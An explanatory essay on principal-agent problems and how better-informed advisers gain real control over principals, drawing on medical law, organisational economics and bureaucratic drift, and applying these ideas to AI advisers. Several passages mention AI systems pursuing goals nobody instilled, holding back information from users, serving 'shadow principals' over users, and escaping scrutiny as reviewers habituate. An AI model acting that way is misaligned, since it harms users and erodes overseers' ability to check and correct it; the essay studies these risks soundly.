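# How better-informed agents come to control the people they serve

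## What is a principal-agent problem, and what counts as capture?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the *principal*, relies on another, the *agent*, to act or advise on its behalf, and the agent knows things that the principal does not. The principal may be a patient, or a body such as a parliament or the shareholders of a company. The agent may be a surgeon, a ministry, a manager or, more recently, a piece of software. An agent that only informs or proposes, and leaves the formal decision to the principal, is an *adviser*. *Capture* occurs when an adviser ends up determining what happens while the principal keeps every right to overrule it.

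In medicine, for example, a patient can refuse any treatment, but she cannot choose one that nobody has told her about. The UK Supreme Court considered which treatments a doctor must mention in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). A patient had come into hospital twice with chest pains and seen the same consultant cardiologist both times. The cardiologist neither prescribed nor discussed anti-inflammatory drugs, because in her professional judgement they were not appropriate. Eight years earlier, in *Montgomery*, the court had held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and of any reasonable alternative treatment. In *McCulloch*, the justices held unanimously that the medical profession decides which alternatives are reasonable, and that a treatment qualifies if a responsible body of medical opinion supports it. A doctor cannot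 limit the discussion to the treatments she prefers, as Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023), a barristers' note on the judgment, points out. But she has to tell the patient about only the "reasonable" options, not all the "possible" ones, according to a summary by AvMA (2023), a British patients' charity.

It is hard to see what else the court could have done, because a list of every possible treatment is no use to a patient who cannot tell the good ones from the bad. Still, the patient is choosing from a list that the doctors control.

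### Hidden action and hidden information

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people engage another to perform a service for them, which involves "delegating some decision making authority to the agent". A strict reading excludes the cardiologist when she only advises, because the patient has delegated no decision to her. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, gave a broader definition that requires only an agent who chooses among alternatives, a choice that affects both parties, some uncertainty, and unequal information. This definition includes advisers, because a recommendation is also a choice among alternatives.

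Arrow distinguished two types of principal-agent problem. In *hidden action*, the principal cannot see what the agent does. The typical hidden action is effort, which is a problem only because the result depends partly on luck; otherwise she could infer his effort from the result. A patient under anaesthetic cannot see how carefully the surgeon operates, and a bad outcome proves little because careful surgeons have them too. In *hidden information*, the agent has observed something that the principal has not, so she may see what he does and still not know whether it was right. For example, a patient may be unable to judge a surgeon's decision to operate based on a scan. Much of the literature calls the two types moral hazard and adverse selection, terms from insurance that Arrow complained fit only special cases.

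Economists have a good remedy for hidden action, which is to pay for results. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give a small worked example. A worker in a gold mine can work hard or shirk, and the owner cannot see which. The mine yields a find worth either $2,000 or $500, and the chance of the larger find is two in three if he works hard but one in three if he shirks. On a fixed wage he gains nothing by working hard, so he shirks. The owner then pays him as little as she can, which in the example is nothing, and expects to make $1,000. If she instead pays him only a $100 bonus for a large find, hard work becomes worth his while. She then expects to make about $1,433, which is the $1,500 an average find is worth when he works hard, minus the bonus's average cost of about $67.

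The bonus works because the owner can count gold. Advice is much harder to pay for in this way, since a patient who has an operation never finds out how she would have done without it. Arrow thought the relationship between physician and patient exemplified the theory "almost perfectly", but observed that physicians' fees don't depend on outcomes at all. Malpractice liability gives physicians a small financial stake in outcomes, but not in ordinary cases. In his account, doctors do their duty largely because of professional ethics and reputation. Hidden information is therefore the half of the problem that matters most for capture, and also the half where the standard remedy, paying for results, is least effective.

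### What the principal loses

*Agency loss* is the gap between the outcome the principal gets and the one she would choose if she had the agent's knowledge. Let θ stand for the facts the agent knows, *d* for the decision, and *U*(*d*, θ) for what that decision is worth to the principal when those are the facts. With the agent's knowledge she would pick *d*\*, the decision that makes *U* largest. Her agency loss is then

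*U*(*d*\*, θ) − *U*(*d*, θ).

She usually cannot calculate this, because θ is exactly what she does not know.

Jensen and Meckling had a broader sum in mind, which they called agency costs. It has three parts:

- *monitoring costs*, which the principal pays to keep the agent in line. They counted budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules here as well as watching and measuring. A patient's fee for a second opinion would be one.
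- *bonding costs*, which the agent pays to guarantee that he will not harm the principal, or that she will get compensation if he does.
- *residual loss*, the money value of the divergence that remains after both have done all the monitoring and bonding that is worth doing.

Residual loss is the concept closest to agency loss, and the qualification at the end of its definition matters. Spending another pound on monitoring makes sense only while it saves more than a pound of loss, so a sensible principal stops before eliminating all loss. Jensen and Meckling held that nobody can in general secure optimal decisions from an agent at zero cost. Finding some agency loss is therefore not evidence that anyone has made a mistake or misbehaved. They also thought that such costs arise in any cooperative effort, including the co-authoring of their own paper.

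Their scheme treats monitoring as something the principal can buy. That is reasonable for shareholders with an outside auditor, but less so when the principal learns about the agent's work from the agent, because spending more may then only get her more of the agent's own account.

### Do the aims have to conflict?

The familiar examples all involve a conflict of interest, as when the owner wants gold and the worker wants a rest. Some definitions include this conflict. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), on handing tasks to AI systems, describes the principal-agent problem as one in which the agent's motivations are not aligned with the principal's. But LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, says that in economics conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem.

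That they are not sufficient is common ground. If the principal knows everything the agent knows, she can in theory write a contract that makes him do what she wants, however little he likes it. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, make the same point in their textbook: with different objectives but no private information, the incentive problem disappears. (A court has to be able to enforce the contract, of course. When both parties know the facts but no third party can check them, economists speak of *non-verifiability*, and the trouble returns.)

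LaCroix argues that conflict is not necessary for a principal-agent problem, because an agent with exactly the principal's incentives can still unintentionally do something she does not want when one of them lacks a fact that the other has. For example, a hand surgeon who wants only what is best for his patient might recommend an operation that will end her pain but leave her with less feeling in two fingers. He does not know that she plays the violin for a living, and she does not know that she will lose any feeling. Neither thinks to mention what the other is missing, so she gets a result she would have refused.

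Not everyone would call this a principal-agent problem. Laffont and Martimort treat conflicting objectives and scattered information as the two basic ingredients of incentive theory. They assign the case of shared aims to the theory of teams, which studies how colleagues who want the same thing should manage what each of them knows. Rauba and colleagues say that unequal information does no harm by itself, provided that agents report truthfully and their incentives fully align with the principal's.

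This disagreement is partly about labels and partly about what "report truthfully" requires. The hand surgeon reports truthfully, but to protect the violinist he would also have to report completely and know which of a thousand details she would care about, in a consultation that lasts perhaps fifteen minutes. Arrow listed the cost of communication among the things that lie beyond the usual boundaries of economic analysis. Rauba and colleagues are right when communication is free and complete, and LaCroix is right when it isn't. The person who bears the loss is usually in the second situation.

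LaCroix also distinguishes human agents, who bring their own interests to a job, from AI systems, which in LaCroix's view have no inherent values, only the objective their makers programmed. On this account, conflict arises because nobody can specify that objective completely and correctly. Rauba and colleagues read the recent evidence differently, citing experiments in which language models pursued goals that nobody had instilled in them. Who is right matters a great deal to a system's developers but less to its users, who face a gap between their aims and its behaviour either way.

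### What capture is, and what it is not

An agent has captured its principal when outcomes follow the agent's aims in a wide range of cases, even though the principal keeps the formal right to decide. Capture differs from agency loss, which measures how far an outcome falls short of what the principal wants.

Suppose a transport minister's officials favour railways, and the country builds a railway. If a minister who preferred roads would have ended up with the same railway, and officials who favoured roads would have got a road out of either minister, then the department has captured the minister, even though she signs every order. The words "over a wide range" are needed because all advisers get their way on something. Officials who can only delay an opening ceremony by a month have not captured their minister. Capture also need not be total, since a captured minister may still reject a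 plainly absurd proposal.

Loss and capture can each occur without the other. A lazy surgeon harms his patient without influencing her decisions. An adviser whom the principal follows in everything may cause her no loss for years, because they happen to want the same things. But if the adviser's aims change, or were never quite what she supposed, the outcomes will change too, and she has nothing in place to detect it. Capture can therefore begin without any conflict of interest. Stocker and Lehr (2025) describe a similar paradox in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*: the better an AI agent serves its user, the more she trusts and depends on it, and the more exposed she is if it goes wrong.

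Ordinary reliance on an expert can look the same as capture from the outside. In both cases, the patient listens, signs the form and has the operation that the surgeon recommended. Following someone who knows more is not itself a sign of capture, since people use agents for their knowledge. The difference is whether the recommendation would respond to the patient's wishes. In ordinary reliance, she chooses the goal and the surgeon works out how to reach it, so the advice changes if she mentions that she plays the violin. If she were captured, the surgeon could recommend the same operation anyway and give a convincing explanation of why it suits violinists.

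Capture does not need deception either. A used-car dealer who hides a fault deceives the buyer and gets one sale out of it, which is hardly control. In the other direction, an agent can shape what the principal sees without giving her a single false belief. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied a model in which a human and an AI assistant share the same goal, though only the human knows exactly what it is, and each sees only part of the world. The assistant *interferes* when it takes an action that leaves the human with a less informative view, although another action with the same effects on the world would have left her a better one. They proved that even an optimal assistant must sometimes do this. One reason is that blocking a view can be the assistant's way of passing on something that only it knows.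 Another is that some people make more mistakes when they have the full information, so that holding some back gives them an easier decision. (Over the assistant's policy as a whole, rather than action by action, an optimal solution without interference always exists.)

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that events she considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. She is less certain, but not misled. This requires her to know the policy, or at least have a well-calibrated guess at it, and few people know that much about any adviser, human or otherwise.

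Most readers will have met the word in *regulatory capture*, where an industry gains control of the public agency that is supposed to regulate it. The agency is the agent, the public or its legislature is the principal, and the captor is a third party. In capture as defined above, the captor is the agent itself. Stocker and Lehr describe something close to regulatory capture when they warn of "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms and advertisers, whose interests an AI agent may quietly put ahead of its user's. They also suggest that when people rely on off-the-shelf commercial agents, the direction of influence may reverse, so that the agent directs the principal, which is capture in the present sense. Their essay is conceptual and measures neither effect. The two could occur together if an advertiser influenced the software that was steering the user.

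An agent that knows more than its principal can gain control over her decisions in several ways. It may select the evidence that reaches her or the options she considers, give her good reason to defer to its judgement, or replace the outcome she chose with another without her noticing. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), on AI decision support, draws on the economists Aghion and Tirole's observation that real authority, or effective control over a decision, goes to whoever controls information and initiative, regardless of who has the formal right to decide. Nothing in the facts of *McCulloch* suggests that the cardiologist wanted anything except her patient's recovery, but she did not mention one drug, and the patient had no occasion to ask for it.

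## When does the right to decide stop being control?

A boss can always reverse her subordinate's decision, but she has little reason to if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things. Aghion and Tirole model this situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions, and ask when the two are held by different people.

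### The model

Suppose the owner of a chain of shops employs a manager to find a site for a new branch. There are several possible sites, and at first neither the owner nor the manager can tell them apart. The sites differ in how much profit they would bring the owner and how much private benefit, such as a shorter drive to work, they would bring the manager. At least one site would be so bad for the owner, and at least one so bad for the manager, that neither would pick a site at random. The owner can also decide not to open a branch, which would leave both of them no better or worse off.

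The owner and the manager then both investigate. The owner learns what every site is worth with probability *E*, and otherwise learns nothing. The manager learns with probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by working harder. The owner's favourite site is worth *B* to her, while the manager's favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. In the simplest version, only two sites are worth considering. One earns her *B* and the other earns her nothing, and α is the chance that she and the manager prefer the same one.

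If the owner knows the payoffs, she picks her favourite and can ignore the manager. If only the manager knows, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because choosing for herself might land her with the disaster and refusing would get her nothing. He then has real authority. If neither knows, he admits it and no branch opens. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can therefore expect

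*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

If *E* = 0.2, *e* = 0.8 and α = 0.6, the owner decides in 20% of cases. The manager in effect decides in 64% (0.8 × 0.8), and nothing happens in the remaining 16%. She expects 0.2*B* from her own choices and 0.64 × 0.6*B* from his, for a total of 0.584*B*. Without him, she would expect 0.2*B* from the same effort.

In the two-site version, the manager's favourite is also hers 60% of the time, so only about 26% of all cases end with a site she would have turned down if she had known. But if his preferences changed, the choice of site would change with them in 64% of cases. By that measure the manager has captured her, even though she makes nearly three times as much as she would without him.

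### Why she checks less as he improves

So far the owner's effort has been a fixed number, but she chooses it, and her choice depends on the manager. If she fails to learn the payoffs, he may still know them, so ignorance gets her *e*α*B* on average. Knowing is worth only (1 − α*e*)*B* more than that. The more often he knows, the less she gains by finding out for herself, and she stops where a little more effort would cost as much as it brought in. If effort costs her 1.3*BE*² (a figure chosen only for illustration), she stops at

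*E* = (1 − α*e*) / 2.6.

With α still at 0.6, this gives the following results.

| Chance that he knows (*e*) | She decides | He in effect decides | No branch | Value of the decision to her | After her cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 0% | 62% | 0.38*B* | 0.19*B* |
| 0.2 | 34% | 13% | 53% | 0.42*B* | 0.27*B* |
| 0.8 | 20% | 64% | 16% | 0.58*B* | 0.53*B* |

Most of the manager's gain in authority comes from knowing more. If the owner had kept checking as much as she did when the manager knew little, he would have decided 53% of cases. Her checking less adds the other 11 points. It is reasonable for her to check less, because the benefit of checking more wouldn't justify the effort. The last column also measures his value to her more fairly than the earlier comparison does, because without him she would have worked harder.

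Her decisions do not always improve, though. Suppose investigating is easier, so that her effort reduces her payoff by only 0.6*BE*². Alone, she would learn the payoffs 83% of the time, and her decisions would be worth 0.83*B* on average. With a manager who knows the payoffs half the time, she investigates less and learns them only 58% of the time. The shops are then in worse places on average, and her decisions are worth only 0.71*B*. She is still better off after subtracting her effort, with 0.50*B* compared with 0.42*B* alone.

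Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, found that decisions can get worse even when the adviser has no aims of its own. In their model, a person receives AI advice and then decides how much effort to put into further checking. She updates her beliefs correctly throughout. They prove that advice never makes her final decisions worse on average when there are only two possibilities, such as ill or well, but that it can when there are three. In one example, a treatment helps severe cases a lot and low-risk cases a little, but harms a third group. Advice can make a doctor confident enough to skip a test she would otherwise have run, even though the result would have been worth having. Like the shop owner, she saves some effort, which their measure of decision quality leaves out. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, an economic analysis of prediction and judgement,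 likewise concludes that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them.

In the version above, the owner and manager investigate at the same time. Aghion and Tirole also consider a version in which she investigates only after he has proposed something. How hard she checks then doesn't depend on how often he has a proposal. With the first cost figure, her effort is *E* = (1 − α)/2.6, or about 15%, whether he is informed a fifth or four-fifths of the time. His real authority still rises from 17% to 68% of cases, but only because he has a proposal more often. People who consult an AI system usually ask first and check afterwards, so this version may fit them better. If so, how hard they check depends on how closely they think the system's aims match their own.

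### The cost of overruling

The manager also investigates less when the owner investigates more, because whenever she knows the payoffs too, she picks her own favourite project and his work is wasted. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, such as that of taxpayers, where everyone knows in advance what counts as cheating and closer inspection improves behaviour. In their model, the owner wants the manager to come up with good projects, and close supervision discourages him from looking.

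A boss may therefore want less control than she could have. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm does best to give her more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, so many that the last one takes up attention worth more than what he directly brings in. The overload commits her to leaving them alone. In a footnote, they add that nobody would believe the same promise if she made it by taking up golf, because she would have time to go back to checking.

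In their account, *overload* is one of several things that increase a subordinate's real authority. *Urgency* is another. If a product will soon be obsolete, every week of checking loses a week of profit, so the boss looks only briefly, or not at all if she trusts the agent enough. *Lenient rules* make it harder for her to step in. For example, if an agent may start work without approval, she has to stop him later at a cost, and does so only when a lot is at stake. A boss with many agents may also want a *reputation* for overruling them only on important matters, so she sometimes lets through a project that she knows is second best.

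Good *performance measurement* also adds to the agent's authority. A bonus for results makes him work harder, so he has a proposal more often, and it gives his superior less reason to check. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where headquarters ran the mature businesses through strict financial targets and gave them little attention, but involved itself closely in aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. Having *several superiors* can increase or reduce the agent's authority. Co-owners who share the profit may each leave the checking to the others. Superiors who want different things may veto more proposals, or the agent may play them off against each other.

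Laboratory evidence supports the claim about initiative, but suggests that principals delegate less readily than the model implies. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) had people play a game in which they could keep authority or delegate it. Many kept it even when delegating would have earned them more. Those in control put in too much effort, and a large share of subordinates put in too little. In a lecture on the same experiment, Fehr (2010) reported that a substantial minority of subordinates did nothing, although they stood to earn more by working. More loss-averse people were more likely to keep authority.

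Overruling can also stop the agent from talking. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who can ask her board for help with a hard problem, but asking makes her look less able and so puts her at risk of dismissal. To keep her talking, shareholders do best to appoint a fairly friendly board, which will sometimes keep her on when a better replacement is available. If she can consult an AI privately and at almost no cost, she needs the board less, and shareholders have to make it friendlier still. In this model, an AI that advises only the agent strengthens her against her principals. The paper offers no data on the size of the effect.

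### A person with a fast AI adviser

Several of these factors matter less when the agent is software. A language model presumably works just as hard after a user rejects its suggestion, so she doesn't need to avoid overruling it to preserve its initiative, or to build a reputation for such restraint. She also doesn't pay it a bonus. Aghion and Tirole's main argument for tolerating some loss of control therefore mostly does not apply.

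The remaining limit is her own attention. If the adviser makes a proposal in seconds and she needs an hour to check it, her checking accounts for nearly all the delay, even though the adviser's speed doesn't make the decision more urgent. The adviser can also produce more proposals than she has time to read.

Programmers who review code written by AI agents are in roughly this position. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 of them through 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the earliest tenth of their reviews and the latest tenth, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote about a fifth fewer comments on specific lines of code. Their approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so they had not become more lenient in general. The median wait for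 a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second, which suggests a growing backlog.

Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than well-founded trust, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality. A reviewer who behaved like Aghion and Tirole's principal would check less as the agents improved, and the figures fit that explanation about as well as they fit overload.

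Lenient rules also seem to apply, often because users choose them. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a news report on a study by Anthropic, experienced users of the company's programming agent tend to stop approving each step but interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. Claude Code is then like the agent who needs no approval to start but whom the boss can stop.

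It is hard to measure who has real authority in such cases. Aghion and Tirole suggested counting how often superiors overrule their agents, but warned that an agent who expects a refusal will not make the proposal. A low count could therefore mean that the superior has all the real authority or almost none. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) instead estimated who made each decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. That looks like ordinary reliance on an expert, with the user choosing the goal. However, an AI model sorted the decisions by reading transcripts, and it is hard to tell from such a count how many of the users' plans began as Claude's suggestions.

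An AI system answers to several superiors. *Behavioural feasible set* describes three levels of control: the vendor trains the system, an organisation configures it, and a user asks it questions. These superiors are only loosely comparable to Aghion and Tirole's co-owners, because the vendor has no vote on the particular decision. But users of the same system may well behave like co-owners, each leaving someone else to find the faults.

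### What the model takes for granted

The manager's authority depends on the owner believing that α is above zero. If she thought that his favourite site would lose her money on average, she would refuse every proposal, and his knowledge would give him no control. But her belief may be wrong. Suppose she believes that α is 0.6 when it is really 0.1. She checks and accepts proposals as often as she would if it were 0.6, but she gets 0.264*B* instead of the 0.584*B* she expects. A shopkeeper would eventually notice such a shortfall in the takings, but a surgeon's patient might not notice that the treatment had done less good than expected.

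An uninformed principal can sometimes keep some control. Aghion and Tirole note that she accepts every proposal in their basic set-up only because no project the agent would propose can hurt her. If one could hurt her, and the agent can prove what he knows, she can refuse to approve his proposal until he shows that it isn't the harmful one. He still chooses among the rest. This works only if she can verify his evidence, so a confident explanation is not enough.

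The manager also admits when he knows nothing, because a blind guess might be a disaster for him too. An AI adviser has no such stake in the outcome and may propose something even when it knows nothing, so the user has to judge both whether it is informed and whether its goals match hers.

Finally, the sites exist before the manager starts looking, so an owner who investigates for herself learns about all of them, including any the manager preferred not to mention. But someone who asks an AI for three options and studies them may learn everything about those three and never hear of a fourth.

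## How do public agencies drift from the lawmakers who created them?

The owner of the chain of shops could overrule her manager whenever she liked, but lawmakers often cannot overrule a public agency. They would have to pass a new law, and they disagree about what it should say. That disagreement lets an agency move policy away from the purpose of the original law, which political scientists call *bureaucratic drift*. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explained how this happens in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), which builds on an article they published in 1987. They argue that an agency can drift even when lawmakers see everything it does.

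### Drift on a line

Suppose pollution policy runs from 0, no limits, to 100, the strictest limits, and currently stands at 30. A new law needs the consent of both chambers of parliament. The lower chamber's ideal is 40 and the upper chamber's is 60, and each prefers whatever is closer to its ideal. The lower chamber will accept anything up to 50, which is as far above its ideal as 30 is below it. The chambers bargain and pass a statute that sets policy at 45.

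Suppose the agency that writes the detailed rules prefers a policy of 70 but writes rules that amount to 60. The lower chamber wants to return to 45, but the upper chamber wanted 60 all along and refuses to pass a correction. The agency can keep policy at 60 for as long as the two chambers' preferences stay the same.

If the agency goes past 60, both chambers can agree to move policy back. At 70, policy is ten points stricter than the upper chamber's ideal, so that chamber would accept anything between 50 and 70. The lower chamber would push for 50. They settle somewhere between 50 and 60, which leaves the agency no better off than if it had stopped at 60. They don't return to the earlier compromise of 45, because the upper chamber would rather leave policy ten points too strict than make it fifteen points too lax.

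By the same reasoning, an agency whose ideal lay anywhere between 40 and 60 could set policy there. Within that range it has captured the parliament, even though the two chambers could abolish it if they agreed to. If both chambers had wanted 45, the agency would have had no room to drift. How far an agency can drift therefore depends on how far apart its overseers are, and giving another overseer a veto can only widen that gap or leave it unchanged. Ignorance lets the agency drift further, because chambers that cannot tell 60 from 70 won't correct either one.

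In the United States, the House, the Senate and the President each have a veto of this kind, ignoring the possibility that Congress overrides the President's. The President also has an advantage over Congress, because he can dismiss the heads of many agencies and issue executive orders without the approval of either chamber.

Drift can benefit some lawmakers, as it does the upper chamber in the example. McCubbins and colleagues still treat the whole coalition that passed the law as the principal, because its members don't know beforehand which way an agency will drift, and cautious politicians would all rather constrain it than take that risk. They acknowledge that the agency in their analysis acts only once, and that more complicated patterns can arise when an agency deals with the same lawmakers year after year.

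McCubbins and colleagues' main illustration is American air pollution law. Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1970, and the courts then held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to prevent significant deterioration of air that was already clean. McCubbins and colleagues argue that the coalition behind the law had not expected this and could not restore its original policy afterwards. In 1977, Congress could still change the procedures by which the EPA makes rules. This is only one case, and the courts moved the policy rather than the agency. But the logic is the same, because Congress cannot overturn a ruling as long as one player with a veto prefers it to the original policy.

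### The bureau that names its price

An earlier theory held that agencies have more power than this because of what lawmakers don't know. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and a 1971 book, Niskanen assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest budget he can get. Both he and the lawmakers know what the bureau's work is worth to the lawmakers, but only he knows what it costs. He makes them a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a fixed amount of work for a fixed sum. Bendor and Moe (1985) list both the bureau's near monopoly on cost information and its control of the agenda among Niskanen's assumptions.

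Suppose a roads bureau can resurface a mile for $60,000. The first mile is worth $100,000 to the lawmakers, because they would start with the worst road, and each further mile is worth about $1,000 less than the one before. They would do best to buy 40 miles, since any mile beyond that costs more than it is worth. Those 40 miles are worth about $3.2 million and cost $2.4 million, a gain of about $800,000. The bureau instead offers 80 miles for $4.8 million, which is almost exactly what 80 miles are worth. The lawmakers may as well accept, because refusing would get them nothing. The bureau's budget is then twice what it would have been for 40 miles, and the lawmakers are almost no better off than with no resurfacing.

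Niskanen concluded that bureaus produce too much. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, showed that a desire for big budgets is not enough to cause this, because the result depends on how the two sides bargain. Suppose the lawmakers do not reveal what the roads are worth to them and make the bureau quote a price per mile first. They would order 30 miles at $70,000, for a budget of $2.1 million, or 40 miles at the bureau's true cost of $60,000, for a budget of $2.4 million. The bureau cannot do the work for less than $60,000, so if it wants the largest budget it quotes its true cost, and the lawmakers buy the right amount. If a mile cost only $30,000, however, the same bureau would get its largest budget by quoting $50,000, and the lawmakers would buy too little. Miller and Moe also found that competition and privatisation, which reformers had proposed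 as cures, do not necessarily help.

Officials also probably don't want large budgets for their own sake. Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, imagines one official with $10 million who must spend all but $100,000 of it on paper for tax forms, and another with $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be the second official. Officials presumably value the part of a budget that nobody has told them how to spend. Niskanen came to take such criticism seriously. Looking back on his book, he named an article by Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger on managers' discretion among the reviews and papers that had most influenced his views.

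Budget figures alone cannot easily show whether Niskanen's theory is right. A growing budget is consistent with the theory, but also with lawmakers wanting more roads. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need the cost figures that, according to the theory, only the bureau has.

### Patrols and alarms

Lawmakers can try to correct drift by watching the agency. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways of doing so. In *police-patrol* oversight, a legislative committee, on its own initiative, examines some of an agency's work for violations. In *fire-alarm* oversight, lawmakers give people affected by the agency the means to find out what it is doing and to complain, and then wait for complaints.

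Patrols take up the time of politicians and their staff, much of it spent on decisions nobody objects to. With fire alarms, the people a law was meant to benefit do the watching at their own expense, and they are likely to know more about their own troubles than a committee would. Politicians who respond also get credit for fixing the problem. McCubbins and Schwartz therefore thought that Congress had good reason to prefer alarms, and that scholars were wrong to conclude that it was neglecting its agencies because they saw few patrols.

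However, an alarm that alerts lawmakers to drift only works if they respond. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that good procedures reduce but do not remove the need for legislators to step in, and that scholars know much less about when individual legislators choose to do so. Stepping in may not be enough, either. When the agency in the example moves policy to 60, the upper chamber will veto a correction no matter how much the lower chamber's supporters complain. An agency has reason to fear an alarm only if lawmakers can then reverse its decision or punish it.

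### Choosing the agency's head and its procedures

Because drift is hard to reverse, McCubbins and colleagues conclude that lawmakers are better off preventing it. The simplest way is to write into the law exactly what the agency must do. This fails when the best policy depends on facts that nobody knows yet, which is often why lawmakers wanted an agency.

Another way to limit drift is to appoint an agency head with similar aims. A head who personally prefers 45 will keep policy at 45 even when nobody is watching. But the players disagree about who counts as similar. A president who wants 60 will look for a head who wants 60, so McCubbins and colleagues expect Congress to keep building in protections against the President's influence.

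Lawmakers can also choose the agency's procedures, which affect policy partly by determining whose information the agency depends on. In the United States, a company has to prove that a drug is safe before selling it, but the government has to prove that a chemical is dangerous before keeping it off the market. Chemical companies can therefore benefit from uncertainty that would hurt a drug company. An agency that has the money to do its own research and help poorly organised groups take part relies less on the groups that can afford to supply it with studies.

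McCubbins and colleagues call the deliberate use of such rules "stacking the deck." Lawmakers may not know what policy they will want in ten years, but they know which groups they want the agency to listen to. If those groups change their minds, the agency's decisions should change too, without a new law. McCubbins and colleagues compare this to an autopilot.

Procedures also cause delay, and in their view lawmakers often want it. Under formal rulemaking, an agency must announce that it is considering a change, ask for comments, hold a hearing much like a trial, and publish its evidence and its reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Policy stays at 45 in the meantime. The upper chamber would welcome a move to 60, but it would still agree to these obstacles because it has to decide before anyone knows which way the agency will go, and a move to 40 would hurt it.

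According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the political scientist Terry Moe's work, a law's opponents also help design the agency it creates, and they want arrangements that stop the agency from working well. Some clumsy procedures may therefore be concessions to people who never wanted the agency, rather than ways for its supporters to control it.

Woods, in the journal *Regulation and Governance*, tested part of the control theory by surveying administrators in American states about requirements to analyse a proposed rule's costs and benefits, risks or economic impact before adopting it. If these requirements help politicians control agencies, administrators who work under them should report that elected officials have more influence over rules. Instead, they reported that officials had less influence, especially where a rule had to pass a cost-benefit test. This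 does not prove that the requirements reduced officials' influence, because the survey measured administrators' perceptions and states with weak politicians may adopt more of these requirements.

### Abdication or quiet control?

Scholars disagree more broadly about what it means when lawmakers leave an agency alone. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) describe two camps. One assumes that officials systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators, and concludes that delegating power means abdicating it. The other points to how much oversight legislators do, and assumes that this oversight is enough.

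If McCubbins and Schwartz are right, a legislature that rarely intervenes may be in full control, because an agency that expects punishment will avoid provoking it. But rare intervention could also mean that nobody is monitoring the agency, or that the agency has stayed inside the gap where nobody can act. A low number of interventions is therefore as hard to interpret as Aghion and Tirole's count of overruled proposals.

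The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, became a test case. By 1979 many people regarded it as a prime example of a runaway agency. Congress held critical hearings that September, and over the next two years it halted a proposed rule on television advertising to children, stopped the commission's most controversial investigations and curbed its powers. A 1982 article in the Cato Institute's archive calls the runaway bureaucracy a myth. It argues that the commission had been doing what the members of its oversight committees wanted, until new members with different views replaced them. On this account, Congress had controlled the FTC all along, and the agency seemed rebellious only because the committees' membership had changed.

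The case shows at least that Congress could stop an agency when enough of its members wanted to. It is weaker evidence that Congress controlled the agency before that, because a commission that was activist for its own reasons would have looked the same as long as the committees happened to agree with it.

Later research has mostly corrected the claim that Congress does not monitor agencies. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committees spend considerable resources on oversight, despite a lingering belief that they don't. Using new data on congressional activity, Selin's *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) found that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Some of that activity is symbolic, as Selin says, so the amount of it proves little about who determines policy. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* finds that oversight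 has a significant effect on what agencies do, although Congress is poorly designed for it. These findings count against the idea that Congress has given up control of agencies entirely, but they don't show that oversight reaches the thousands of decisions that never become an issue in Congress.

### Capture by volume

Fire-alarm oversight depends on outsiders who can understand what an agency is doing. In a technical field, they may have all the documents and still not understand it. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how people can gain control of a decision by supplying too much information. Wagner's main example is the EPA, which has to take advice from the companies it regulates, so the agency is the principal and the companies are its advisers.

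American law requires an agency to consider everything that anyone submits about a proposed rule. Submitting material takes far less work than reading it, and submissions can be any length. Anyone who might want to challenge the rule in court has to raise the objection during the comment period or lose the right to do so, so a careful lawyer includes everything. As the file grows, groups with little money can no longer afford to read it, let alone explain to their donors why they should. Some give up halfway through. Agency staff then face detailed submissions from one side, backed by a credible threat to sue, with nobody to point out which details are trivial or wrong. The rule can shift in that side's favor even if staff give in on only some points.

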